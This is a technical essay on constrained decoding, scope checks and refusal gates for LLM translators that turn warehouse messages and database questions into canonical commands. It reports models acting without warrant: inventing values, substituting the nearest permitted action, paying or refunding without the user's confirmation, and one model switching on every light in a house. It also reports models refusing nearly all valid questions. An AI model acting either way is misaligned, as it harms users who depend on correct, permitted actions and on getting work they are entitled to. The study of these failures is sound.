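Computing c exactly is usually impractical, because it means adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation. Park and colleagues estimate it by drawing many samples and recording which paths fail, but on some problems their method had barely improved after 2,000 samples. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program, once per grammar, to predict c from the parser's state. Across 14 grammars, their method's output distribution was on average four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's, by a standard measure of divergence. The method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

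A warehouse developer might use such a correction to get better translations of in-scope requests. It can't help with out-of-scope ones, because even the ideal distribution assigns all its probability to canonical sentences.

### Why the scope check becomes empty

Let T be the translator, and let C(s) be 1 if the string s belongs to L(G) and 0 if it does not. Suppose T returns a member of L(G) for every input. Then:

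1. For every message x, T(x) is in L(G), so C(T(x)) = 1.
2. A result that is the same for every x carries no information about x.

If 30 of every 100 messages are out of scope, then so are 30 of every 100 that pass the check. Random keystrokes would also pass. The proof also applies to the projection method of Marzoev and colleagues.

The assumption about T can fail in practice. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits the guarantee to exact engines and completed strings, so a software fault or a time limit can still leave an invalid string. The scope check is therefore still worth running, and it also catches sentences that the decoder wrongly allows because its copy of the grammar is faulty. In these cases the check is testing the decoder, and a pass still gives no information about the worker's message.

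#### The forklift message, step by step

One of the three warehouse workers typed "shift a dozen red crates from bay 1 over to bay 3 unless the forklift is out". Suppose the translator has correctly written "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" and must now choose the next token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unless" | 0.85 | no | 0 |
| End of sentence | 0.10 | yes | 1.0 |
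| All others | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The text is already a complete canonical sentence and is not the beginning of any longer one, so only the end token is legal. Dividing that token's probability, 0.10, by the total probability of all legal tokens, also 0.10, gives 1.0. The output therefore omits the condition but still passes the scope check.

Without the constraint, a decoder that always picks the most probable token would have written "unless", and the scope check would have correctly rejected the result. A decoder that samples tokens according to their probabilities would have failed the check nine times out of ten. The model's probabilities reflected the condition, but the constraint kept "unless" out of the output, so the check could not detect the problem.

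Masking works well when the best legal alternative means the same as the blocked token, as "3" does for "three" and "cell_number" for "cell_phone". But nothing in the warehouse grammar means "unless", so any legal replacement for it changes the meaning. The parser can't tell these cases apart because it checks only the form of the output. Masking also forces the translator to add a quantity the user didn't give in "red crates to bay 3", because only the numbers from 1 to 100 are legal after "move".

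*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a constraint excludes things a model would normally write. It tested a constraint for the programming language TypeScript that left out some of the language's features, such as types defined by the programmer. In one test, the strongest of six models solved 82.3% of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Part of the loss came from programs that hit the time or length limit after the constraint had blocked the model's usual way of writing them.

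Biagiola and colleagues then varied how much of a language the grammar covered. A complete grammar raised the number of correct programs by up to 54% for a small model and by 2.5% for a large one, while incomplete grammars reduced that number by as much as 97%. In TypeScript, a model blocked by the grammar can keep writing until it runs out of time, which is a visible failure, whereas the warehouse grammar ends the sentence immediately and gives no sign that anything went wrong.

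### Saving the warning

#### Recording the legal mass

The decoder has to compute the legal mass in order to rescale the probabilities, so it can store the value at almost no cost. Multiplying the values from every step gives a score for the whole sentence:

S = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ.

In the forklift example, S is about 0.10 if the legal mass was close to 1 at every earlier step. The system could refuse any translation whose score is below a threshold, though choosing that threshold is a separate problem.

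Reddy and colleagues show that a sentence's probability under masking equals its original probability divided by the score S, so a score of 0.10 means that masking made the sentence ten times as probable. In the binary example, the legal mass for 00000 is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so S is 1/16. Dividing the original probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2, matching the result above.

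The score can raise false alarms, because formatting often makes the legal mass low. A chat model might begin its reply with "Sure", so masking would remove most of its probability at the first token even if the translation would have been perfect. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured this with models that had to name a suitable software tool. For the largest model, the typical share of probability on forbidden first tokens was 0.27 when the prompt was plain text and 0.99 when the same prompt used the model's chat format. When nearly every message scores badly, the score can't separate good translations from bad ones. Even with plain prompts, the forbidden share predicted harm from the constraint only when it was above about 0.48.

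Developers can reduce these false alarms by training the translator until the legal mass is close to 1 on ordinary in-scope messages. Another method, from Reddy and colleagues, has the model write a free draft first and then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view. On school mathematics problems, this raised one small model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%. In the warehouse, the draft would preserve the word "unless", and the scope check could examine the draft before the constraint removed anything. But the check would then refuse drafts with harmless formatting errors too.

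The score can also be excellent when the translation has lost a condition. If a translator is trained only on in-scope pairs, nothing follows the second bay in its training data. It might then give the end token a probability of 0.99 after "bay 3", whatever the worker wrote next.

#### Adding an "unsupported" output

The developer can also let the translator mark a request as out of scope by adding the word "unsupported" to the grammar that constrains its output. The scope check still uses the generator's original grammar, so it rejects this word and accepts everything else the translator can write. The check's result can vary again, but it only shows whether the translator wrote "unsupported".

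If the new word, "unsupported", is legal only as the first token, the translator has to choose between it and "move" before writing anything else. Once it has written "move", it can't switch to "unsupported", just as the binary decoder can't recover after choosing 0. In the forklift example, the end token would still be the only legal choice after "bay 3".

Suppose the developer therefore makes "unsupported" legal after a complete sentence too, and the model gives it 0.02 of the 0.05 that was on tokens other than "unless" and the end token. The legal tokens' probabilities now total 0.12, so rescaling gives the end token 0.10/0.12, or 83%, and "unsupported" 17%. Rescaling shares out the 0.85 on "unless" in proportion to the legal tokens' own probabilities, rather than giving it all to "unsupported", which points to the same problem. As a result, the translator usually still drops the condition.

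Lee's experiment suggests that small models often fail to use such an option. The prompt told the models to choose one of ten tools, or to answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model in English and Korean. Compared with free writing, constrained decoding improved the choice of tool in all six combinations of size and language. But when no tool was suitable, it made correct refusals clearly less common in four of the six, with no clear change in the other two. In the worst case they fell from 65.0% to 35.5%, even though the format always allowed "None".

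These models had at most 4 billion parameters, and a larger translator would probably decline more reliably. Training on examples of requests that should lead to "unsupported" would also help, but the generator can't supply them because everything it produces is in scope. People have to write or collect them, and they can't cover everything workers might ask for. For example, a translator that has learned to decline requests containing "unless the forklift is out" may still drop "once the floor is dry" from another request.

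### When the bound on damage is worth having

Constrained decoding keeps the protection that a scope check already gives after an unconstrained translator. The specialist never receives a malformed input, and the worst possible outcome is a wrong action from the permitted set:

harm from one message ≤ the greatest harm that any sentence in L(G) can cause.

The guarantee holds for misspelled messages, hostile messages and messages unlike anything in the translator's training data. It does not depend on new inputs resembling old ones, as most safeguards built from learned components do.

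The constraint adds coverage to this protection by letting the system act on requests that it would otherwise have refused because of a format error. In the PICARD test, it added about five right answers and five wrong ones per hundred questions. At those rates, the constraint is worth using only if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good, compared with giving no answer. This is often true of a search tool whose users can see a bad result and try again, but rarely true of payments.

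The bound is most useful when even the worst permitted action does little harm, is easy to notice and is easy to reverse. In the warehouse, the worst sentence usually sends 100 items to the wrong bay, where somebody notices them and moves them back. If a generator produced "pay [amount] to [supplier]", with amounts up to a million dollars, the bound would be a million dollars per message. The bound also does not limit how often mistakes happen, and many small ones can add up to a large loss.

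Harm can also depend on facts that the canonical sentence leaves out. Moving 12 crates to bay 3 is normally harmless, but the worker may have added the condition about the forklift because the move is dangerous unless that condition is met. To estimate the worst case, a developer has to consider every permitted sentence in every situation where the system might carry it out.

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, points out that PICARD can guarantee a valid query but not one that answers the user's question. A sales manager who sees only the resulting figure has no practical way to tell whether the query answered the question. For systems that give answers, much of the harm happens outside the system, when somebody acts on a wrong answer. Wu considers the problem worse for systems that act, because someone can later correct a wrong figure, but an executed action has already happened.

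Developers can lower the bound by removing sentences from the grammar. If the warehouse generator stopped at 20 items per order instead of 100, the largest possible mistake would shrink by four-fifths. But an order for 50 crates would then be out of scope, and a constrained translator that couldn't decline it would turn it into an order for between 1 and 20.

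## Out-of-scope requests that come out as valid ones

The scope check protects the specialist from unfamiliar input, but it doesn't protect the translator, which is also a model and has to process whatever people type.

In a home-automation test, *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) shows how often out-of-scope requests can come out as valid commands. The test used nine language models as translators for Wactorz, an open-source program that controls lights, locks and other devices. Each model received a request and a list of every device at the site, either a real household or a real office, and had to return commands in a fixed format. Of the 116 requests, 39 called for a device the site did not have, and the correct response to those was an empty list.

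The nine models returned a total of 70 commands for the impossible requests. Of these, 53 (76%) named a real device at the site, but not the one the user had asked for, so a check for valid device names would pass them. The check would stop the other 17. Constrained decoding would turn those 17 into commands for real devices as well, unless the model could return an empty list.

Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, acted on 87% of the impossible requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 acted on none. All nine models had the same prompt, which told them never to substitute a different device and warned that acting on the wrong one was far worse than doing nothing. The translator therefore adds an unguarded way for impossible requests to get through, though how many do depends heavily on the model used.

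### Five ways to get a valid but wrong command

In the warehouse, a translator could go wrong in at least five ways, and the scope check would accept the result every time.

| Failure | The worker types | The system runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3 but leave any damaged ones" | "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" |
| Invented value | "top up bay 3 with red crates from bay 1" | "move 10 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" |
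| Nearest permitted action | "hold 12 red crates in bay 1 for the bay 3 team" | "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" |
| False premise | "take all 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3", when bay 1 holds 30 | "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" |
| Silent choice | "move 12 red crates from bay 4 two bays along" | "move 12 red crates from bay 4 to bay 6" |

Dropped conditions also occur in real systems. When Kasnesis and colleagues ran Wactorz in a real building, they asked it to turn on the living-room lights when the living-room door opened. The building had no door sensor. With Claude Sonnet 5 handling every step, the system switched on every light in the house. Two cheaper configurations correctly replied that there was no sensor.

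Models fill in invented values when a format requires something the user left out. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a small model that was asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait. It called a function that looks up gene variants and entered "Lion" as the variant's identifier.

The nearest permitted action can be the opposite of what the worker wanted, as when "hold" becomes "move". *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should. If the available tools can't achieve the goal, as here, the agent must say so, and a workaround with a different tool counts as a failure.

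A translator that receives only the message can't detect a false premise about the stock. In the example, either "all" or "12" must be wrong, but only the stock records show this. Kovalenko and Redchych asked an office assistant model to reply to people who had never sent a message, and one version sent a reply anyway in 29 of 47 tasks.

The same version had to schedule meetings with a contact whose name matched two entries in the address book. It invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 tasks. None of the versions trained by Kovalenko and Redchych learned to ask which contact the user meant.

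Some of these requests are in scope. A worker who writes "top up bay 3" may mean exactly 10 crates, and one who writes "two bays along" may mean bay 6. Both requests have a canonical sentence, but the translator can only guess which one from the message, so it would need to ask the worker. Asking wouldn't help with the order to hold crates, because the generator has no sentence for holding anything.

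### Questions that a database can't answer

The closest well-studied case is text-to-SQL, the translation of questions into database queries, with SQL as the canonical form.

In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o draft questions that a database of cancer biomarkers could not answer. They checked the drafts and kept 80, ten in each of eight categories. The open model Llama 3.3 70B had to either write a query or reply that the question was unanswerable.

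With only rules about when to decline, the model recognized 37% of the 80 unanswerable questions. Adding examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions to the prompt raised this to almost 80%, without lowering accuracy on a separate set of 99 answerable questions. The higher figure is probably optimistic, because the software chose the unanswerable examples for each test question by picking the most similar of the other 79.

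With the improved prompt, the model caught nearly every question that needed an explanation, a missing column or knowledge from outside the database. It caught only half of those about values missing from the database, such as genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues". The model had access to the column names but not to every value in the columns, like a translator without access to the stock records.

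*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test on 16 models, including several released in 2026. It paired each of 1,800 ordinary questions about databases with a flawed version, usually made by rewriting the question to be ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to answer. The models received both versions under three prompts. The first only asked for SQL, although the output format allowed the model to return nothing. The second warned that the question might contain errors, and the third stated that the question was flawed, which was false for the originals.

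| Prompt | Flaws noticed | Abstention score on flawed questions | Original questions that received a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 32% | 0.177 | 99% |
| Warning of possible errors | 67% | 0.635 | 90% |
| Statement that the question is flawed | 93% | 0.936 | 52% |

The abstention score runs from 0, when a model always writes a complete query, to 1, when it never does. With the plain prompt, the models answered almost every question, flawed or not. The third prompt produced many more refusals, but largely because the models accepted the prompt's claims. The largest Qwen3.5 model wrote almost no queries for flawed questions, but it also refused 99.6% of the original questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the warning achieved the best compromise, detecting 71% of the flaws while still writing queries for 99.5% of the originals.

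Lin and colleagues also examined 8,000 failures to see how the models had made flawed questions look answerable. In 73% of them, the model had added an assumption that neither the question nor the database supported, such as a made-up threshold or a particular reading of a vague word. Three of the five warehouse failures are of this kind: the invented value, the nearest permitted action and the silent choice.

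The model dropped a complete condition in less than 1% of the failures, but that figure is a poor guide to how often a translator would drop one in the warehouse. SQL can express most conditions that people put in a question, and most of the flaws in the test removed information or made it vague. The warehouse grammar can't express any condition, so a translator has far more reason to drop one.

### When no function fits

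Tests of function calling measure the same problem in another format. The best known, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), has an irrelevance category of 240 prompts for which none of the available functions is suitable, so the correct response is not to call any.

Kovalenko and Redchych used this category to test small models before and after training on generated data. Their generator produced tasks for a simulated office assistant, and they mixed these with public examples of tool use. The main model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

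| Version of Qwen3-4B | Irrelevant prompts declined, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 213 |
| Trained on generated and public examples | 180 |
| Same, plus refusals when a needed tool is missing | 180 |
| Same, plus refusals when a similar tool can't do the job | 215 |

Training raised the model's success rate on its office tasks from 53% to 99% but made it worse at declining requests that no function fitted. The decline was larger in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which declined 81% of the irrelevant prompts before training and 35% after. In the failures that Kovalenko and Redchych sampled, the model called the function closest in topic. For example, when asked for an external rate of return, it called a function that computes the internal rate of return.

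The training data explains the mistake. All 14,999 public examples contained a function call, and none of the generated tasks included a function that looked suitable but wasn't, so the model learned to call a function when its topic matched the request. A translator trained only on the warehouse generator's sentences would have the same gap in its training.

Examples of refusal help only if they show the right kind of case. Examples in which the needed tool was missing did not teach the model to refuse when a similar but unsuitable tool was available. The last version in the table learned to do so from 1,500 added examples. However, in 547 online-shopping tasks, it paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 64 times, compared with 24 times without those examples.

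Too many refusals in the training data can also stop a model from calling functions it should call. Kovalenko and Redchych's first version learned stock refusals from the public examples. It failed to call a function for 374 of 400 simple prompts that included a suitable one, often replying that it had no access to the function in its prompt.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports lower error rates for three other fine-tuned models, which wrongly called a function on 17, 11 and 6 of the 240 prompts. In every case, the function's name or parameters overlapped with the request. One model called `lawsuit_search` in response to a request about traffic laws in Texas.

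A model can also ask for more information. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models correctly choose between calling a function, asking a question and saying that the functions can't help. Leading models had considerable room for improvement. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, helped much more than ordinary fine-tuning.

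Preference training had the opposite effect on Kovalenko and Redchych's model, which declined 186 irrelevant prompts before the training and 165 after it. Many of their training pairs favoured a call over a refusal, but none favoured a justified refusal over a call. The method strengthens whichever choice the pairs favour, so a warehouse developer would need pairs of both kinds.

A high refusal score can be misleading. The Berkeley software counts any answer without a readable function call as a correct refusal, so Phi-4-mini scored 100% because the software could not read any of its calls. In the home-automation test, the smallest Qwen3.5 model never acted on an impossible request, but it returned an empty list for all 116 requests. A report has to give the refusal score alongside the share of valid requests on which the model acts.

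### Which requests slip through

Models seem likely to refuse requests that are clearly out of scope and accept those that resemble valid ones. The function-calling errors fit this pattern, as does an experiment in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which gave six leading vision-language models 6,069 instructions for a robot, each with an image. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the instruction referred to a missing object, but 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object.

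But the breakdowns in the database tests aren't fully consistent. Lin and colleagues found large differences between kinds of flaw when the prompt warned of possible errors.

| Kind of flaw | Noticed |
|---|---|
| Conditions that contradict each other | 97% |
| Question that contradicts the database's structure | 92% |
| Request that SQL can't express | 90% |
| Request that needs outside knowledge | 86% |
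| Vague concept with no single matching field | 76% |
| Missing condition | 61% |
| Missing table or column | 59% |
| Ambiguous wording | 24% |
| Unclear intent | 19% |

The models detected almost all questions with two contradictory conditions, even though such questions can be entirely about the database's subject. With the best prompt, Saxer and colleagues' model caught only 30% of ambiguous questions like "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?", where several columns contain scores. But it caught all those like "What are the genes that cause it?" and 90% of those like "Which biomarkers are more reliable?" Each category had only ten questions, so one question changes the figure by ten points.

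The home-automation test groups are too small to show that requests are harder to handle when they use a plausible name for a missing device. Kasnesis and colleagues included 12 such requests and 12 for a device that neither site owned. Gemma 4 E4B handled 9 of the first group and 11 of the second correctly, while the larger Gemma 4 12B handled all 12 of the first and 11 of the second.

A better explanation may be that models detect a flaw when the wording reveals it. An "it" that refers to nothing is visible in the request, as are two incompatible conditions in the same sentence. The word "score" looks normal until someone compares it with the list of columns and finds several that fit. Lin and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that models mainly detect open contradictions and familiar limits of SQL.

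On this account, a warehouse translator would probably refuse the question about the night shift and detect that "move 5 red crates from bay 2 to bay 2" makes no sense. "Top up bay 3" is riskier because it sounds like a complete order, and the order to hold crates is somewhere in between. A general model's training data includes a lot of text about what SQL can't do, but the limits of the warehouse grammar have to be supplied in its prompt or through further training. The 90% figure for requests that SQL can't express may therefore be too high for a private format.

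### What this does to the error rate

Even a small share of out-of-scope requests can cause most of a system's wrong actions. Suppose 1,000 requests reach the warehouse, 900 of them in scope. The translator produces a command for every in-scope request and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 45 wrong commands. It turns 80 of the 100 out-of-scope requests into valid commands and declines the other 20. Out-of-scope requests therefore cause 80 of the 125 wrong actions.

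| Requests | Right action | Wrong action | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in scope | 855 | 45 | 0 |
| 100 out of scope | 0 | 80 | 20 |

The system acts on 980 requests and gets 125 wrong, a risk of 12.8%. Out-of-scope requests make up a tenth of the traffic but cause 80 of the 125 wrong actions, or 64%. A developer who tested the translator only on in-scope requests, as Campagna and colleagues did with Genie, would expect an error rate of 5%.

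Refusing out-of-scope requests more reliably would help more than translating in-scope ones more accurately. If the translator made no mistakes on in-scope requests, 80 of 980 actions (8.2%) would still be wrong. If it kept its 5% error rate but let through only 10 of the 100 out-of-scope requests, 55 of 910 actions (6.0%) would be wrong.

The same calculation works for any mix of requests. Let f be the share of requests that are out of scope, a the share of those that become valid commands, and e the error rate on in-scope requests. Then

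risk = ((1 − f)e + fa) / ((1 − f) + fa).

The example uses f = 0.1, a = 0.8 and e = 0.05, but f could be higher in real traffic. Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were ambiguous or otherwise unanswerable. With f = 0.2 and the other values unchanged, the risk rises to 20.8%.

The assumption that 80% get through is also plausible for a translator without special instructions. If we read Lin and colleagues' abstention score as a refusal rate, about 82% of flawed questions got through with the plain prompt. Applying their averages for that prompt to the 1,000 warehouse requests gives a risk of about 13%. With the warning, about 37 out-of-scope requests would become commands and the risk would fall to 9%, but the system would also refuse 87 of the 900 in-scope requests.

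All 980 commands are valid canonical sentences, so the log doesn't show which 125 are wrong. Wu makes the same point about a system that is right 85% of the time but can't indicate which answers are right.

### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

Newer models decline more often. With the plain prompt in Lin and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 detected 26% of the flaws and the later GPT-6.1 Sol detected 42%. Claude Opus improved from 28% in version 4.6 to 49% in version 5.5, the highest of the 16 models. In the home-automation test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 declined all 39 impossible requests, and Gemma 4 26B, which a developer can run locally, declined at least 38.

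Progress is less clear when the prompt already warns of possible errors. With that warning, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 72% of the flaws and GPT-5.4 detected 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. More computation doesn't always help either. In the robot experiment, larger versions of GPT-5.4 declined about as often as smaller ones, and versions that used more reasoning declined less often.

Still, a strong model with a clear instruction to decline could remove most of the problem in the warehouse. If it declined 98 of the 100 out-of-scope requests and changed nothing else, 47 of 902 actions would be wrong, or 5.2%. Nearly all of these errors would be mistranslations of in-scope requests. That rate may well be good enough where mistakes are easy to reverse.

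But a refusal rate is a different kind of evidence from the scope check. The check gives the right answer for every possible string, whereas a refusal rate describes how a model behaved on a sample. Even a perfect score on a small sample proves little. If a model wrongly acts on a share r of impossible requests, the probability that it declines 39 in a row is

(1 − r)³⁹.

A model that acts on about 7.4% of out-of-scope requests, or roughly one in 14, has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 39 of them. A perfect score on 39 requests is therefore compatible with that error rate at the 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 out-of-scope requests without a mistake.

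This calculation also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test. The generator defines the whole set of meanings to test for in-scope requests, but no program defines everything else that workers might type, so there is no obvious way to sample it fairly. Claude Sonnet 5 acted on none of the 39 impossible requests in the prepared test, but then switched on every light in the house in response to the request about the living-room door. Any update to the model would require a new test.

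If the commands pay invoices instead of moving crates, a system that refuses 99.9% of out-of-scope requests would still turn one in 1,000 into a payment, which could be large.

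## Gates and confidence scores

Developers can add a separate check instead of relying on the translator to decline requests. The check turns each request into a number and refuses the request if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. An input gate computes this number from the user's words before translation, while a confidence score is computed afterward and estimates whether the translation is right. *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Dong, Quirk and Lapata, 2018) combined early forms of both in one learned score, based on signs such as unknown words in the input and low probabilities in the output.

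### Distance from known requests

A distance gate compares the user's message with in-scope messages that the developers have collected, and refuses it if none is close enough. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, build one from a small embedding model with 22 million parameters:

1. Embed every collected message as a vector of 384 numbers.
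2. Split the messages on each topic into two clusters and find the centre of each cluster.
3. Give each cluster a radius r = μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from its messages to its centre.
4. For a new message, divide its distance from each centre by that cluster's radius. Accept the message if the smallest result is at most 1.

The threshold therefore depends on λ, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.5 or 1 using some out-of-scope examples. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 16% of a cluster's own messages fall outside its radius at λ = 1, and about 31% at λ = 0.5. Some of these will fall within another cluster's radius, but the gate will probably still reject many in-scope requests.

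On a set of 77 kinds of banking request, the gate's F1 score for out-of-scope requests was 94.0% when a quarter of the kinds were in scope and 86.5% when three quarters were. (F1 combines the share of out-of-scope requests that a gate catches with the share of its refusals that are correct.) Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to crowding, since more in-scope kinds leave less space between them. But the mix of requests also changed. If all 77 kinds are about equally common, a gate that refused every request would score 86% in the first case and 40% in the second, so the lower score does not show that the gate got worse.

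Gates like this test a message's topic, which is a much coarser test than whether the message fits the grammar. The question about tomorrow's night shift would fall far outside the warehouse clusters, but a good translator already declines it. The forklift message would probably fall inside them because it shares most of its words with ordinary orders.

### Reading the translator's internal states

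A gate can also use the numbers that a language model computes internally while reading a request. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) does this for questions about databases. A model with 8 billion parameters reads the question and a description of the database. Before the model writes any SQL, a small second network, called a probe, takes the vectors that one of the model's middle layers produced for every token and uses them to compute the probability that the database can answer the question. The system refuses if that probability is below a threshold chosen on separate development data.

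The description of the database is usually much longer than the question, and the evidence of a problem may be a single missing column. Ren and colleagues therefore added a learned filter to the probe that can reduce the influence of irrelevant parts of the description. The probe has four layers and 19 million parameters. Training it takes about 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one graphics processor, and leaves the language model unchanged.

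The tests used 300 held-out questions from each of four datasets. MD-Enterprise is a private set of business questions in Chinese, AMBROSIA pairs ambiguous questions with clear ones, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension rather than SQL, and TriageSQL mixes answerable and unanswerable database questions. The table gives F1 scores in percent, and every row except the last uses Qwen3-8B.

| Method | MD-Enterprise | AMBROSIA | SQuAD 2.0 | TriageSQL | Mean |
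|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentRefusal | 98.8 | 80.9 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier probe | 97.8 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 72.7 | 58.0 | 82.4 | 66.6 | 70.0 |
| Asking DeepSeek's chat model | 97.2 | 70.3 | 87.4 | 77.8 | 83.2 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the mean was 88.5%. LatentRefusal scored lowest on the ambiguous questions, where the earlier, simpler probe did just as well. The filter raised the TriageSQL score from 85.4% to 87.1%, a gain within the margin of error for 300 questions. A purely linear probe reached only 70.4%.

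An F1 score doesn't show whether a gate tends to refuse answerable questions or let unanswerable ones through. For TriageSQL, Ren and colleagues also report 85.0% accuracy, 77.2% precision and 99.8% recall, but they don't specify whether precision and recall refer to the answerable or the unanswerable questions. Together, the three figures imply that about half the questions were of each kind, and that the probe either refused about 30% of the answerable questions or let through about 30% of the unanswerable ones, with almost no errors on the other kind.

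The probe is also faster than sampling. The language model has to read the question anyway, which takes about 52 milliseconds, and the probe adds 2. Measuring disagreement among ten samples takes ten runs, or between 520 and 740 milliseconds (the paper's figures differ). Comparing sampled SQL queries properly can also require executing them, which defeats the purpose of a safety gate. The probe can refuse a question before the system has written or run anything.

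This speed requires access to the model's internal states, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. The probe also misses near matches, such as a question about revenue when the database has only gross profit. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further training for each new subject.

### The thousand requests with a gate

In the earlier count of 1,000 warehouse requests, the translator turned 80 of the 100 out-of-scope requests into valid commands. Suppose a gate stops 90% of those 80 and wrongly refuses 5% of the 900 in-scope requests.

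| Requests | Right action | Wrong action | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in scope | 812 | 43 | 45 |
| 100 out of scope | 0 | 8 | 92 |

The system acts on 863 requests and gets about 51 wrong, so the risk falls from 12.8% to 5.9%. The gate prevents 74 wrong actions, but it also prevents 43 correct ones, reducing the number of correct actions from 855 to about 812. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong action is compared with withholding a correct one.

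The developer can set the 5% directly by scoring known in-scope messages and placing the threshold so that 5% of them fall outside it. The developer can't set the 90% this way because it depends on what else people type, and measuring it requires out-of-scope messages.

### Scoring the finished translation

Most of the remaining errors are the 43 in-scope requests that the translator got wrong. An input gate can't detect these directly, because it doesn't receive the translation as input. A confidence score can, and the one that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that the translator gave to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sentence. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, preferred the minimum to the average, because one doubtful token can have little effect on the average of a long output. The table shows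 the difference for a translation of ten tokens.

| Token probabilities | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The average token probability can be the same whether one token is very doubtful or many are slightly doubtful. The minimum is low when a single token is very doubtful, which might be the number of crates, and the product is also low when many tokens are slightly doubtful.

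Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, measured how often each of these scores was higher for a right query than for a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On the Spider benchmark, the rate was 75–80% for the product, depending on which model supplied the probabilities, compared with 64–69% for the minimum and 54–62% for the average. Query length may have helped the product, because a longer query has more probabilities to multiply, which lowers its score, and is probably wrong more often. Warehouse sentences are all about the same length, so the product might have less of an advantage there.

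None of these scores is the probability that the translation is correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes that a model answering mathematical questions can give high probability to an answer that follows from its own faulty reasoning. Developers therefore use labelled examples to rescale the scores, so that about 90% of translations scored 0.9 are correct. The rescaling may not work on new material. When Ramachandran and Sarawagi fitted it on some databases and tested it on others, 90% of the Spider queries scored above 0.9 were correct. On the harder BIRD benchmark, only 73% were, and just 3% of all the correct queries scored above 0.9.

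With constrained decoding, the score has to use the probabilities from before masking, which hid the translator's doubt about the forklift message.

#### Disagreement among samples

Another score comes from running the translator several times with some randomness and measuring the share of runs that give the most common result. If ten runs on "move a few red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" produce an order for 3 crates five times, 4 crates three times and 5 crates twice, the score is 0.5. Canonical form makes the results easy to compare, because two warehouse sentences mean the same thing only if they are identical. Comparison is harder in SQL, where the same query can be written in many ways.

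*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared six confidence scores on eight datasets, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Agreement among samples was the best score on seven datasets, ranking a better output above a worse one between 60% and 82% of the time. The eighth dataset involved extracting fields from text, the closest task to filling in a warehouse order. On that dataset, a score based on token probabilities did better, at 82% against 73% for agreement.

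Agreement between runs does not reveal an error that the translator makes every time. If the grammar blocks "unless", ten runs on the forklift message may all produce the same order without the condition and get a perfect score of 1.0.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal abstention is a way to choose the threshold so that wrong actions stay below a chosen level. The developer collects n past requests, labels the right response to each, and runs the system on them. For each possible threshold, W is the number of requests on which the system would act wrongly. The developer then picks the lowest threshold for which

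(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable share of wrong actions. If new requests come from the same source as the labelled ones, the expected share of new requests that lead to a wrong action is at most α. The proof makes no assumption about how good the translator or the score is. A poor score just leads to more refusals.

With 1,000 labelled requests and α = 5%, the rule allows 49 wrong actions. The gated warehouse system makes about 51, so a confidence threshold would have to remove two more. For α = 0.1%, which might suit a payment system, the developer needs at least 999 labelled requests, and with 999 the rule allows no wrong actions.

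This version of the guarantee counts wrong actions as a share of all requests. A system that acted on only 100 of the 1,000 requests and got 49 wrong would satisfy it, although nearly half its actions were wrong. Kotte instead limits the risk W/A, the share of actions that are wrong, and asks for a bound that holds with 90% probability. The simplest such bound adds a safety margin to the measured risk:

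W/A + √(ln 20 / 2A) ≤ α.

For the gated system, with A = 863 and a measured risk of 5.9%, the margin is 4.2 percentage points, so the developer could promise a risk of about 10%.

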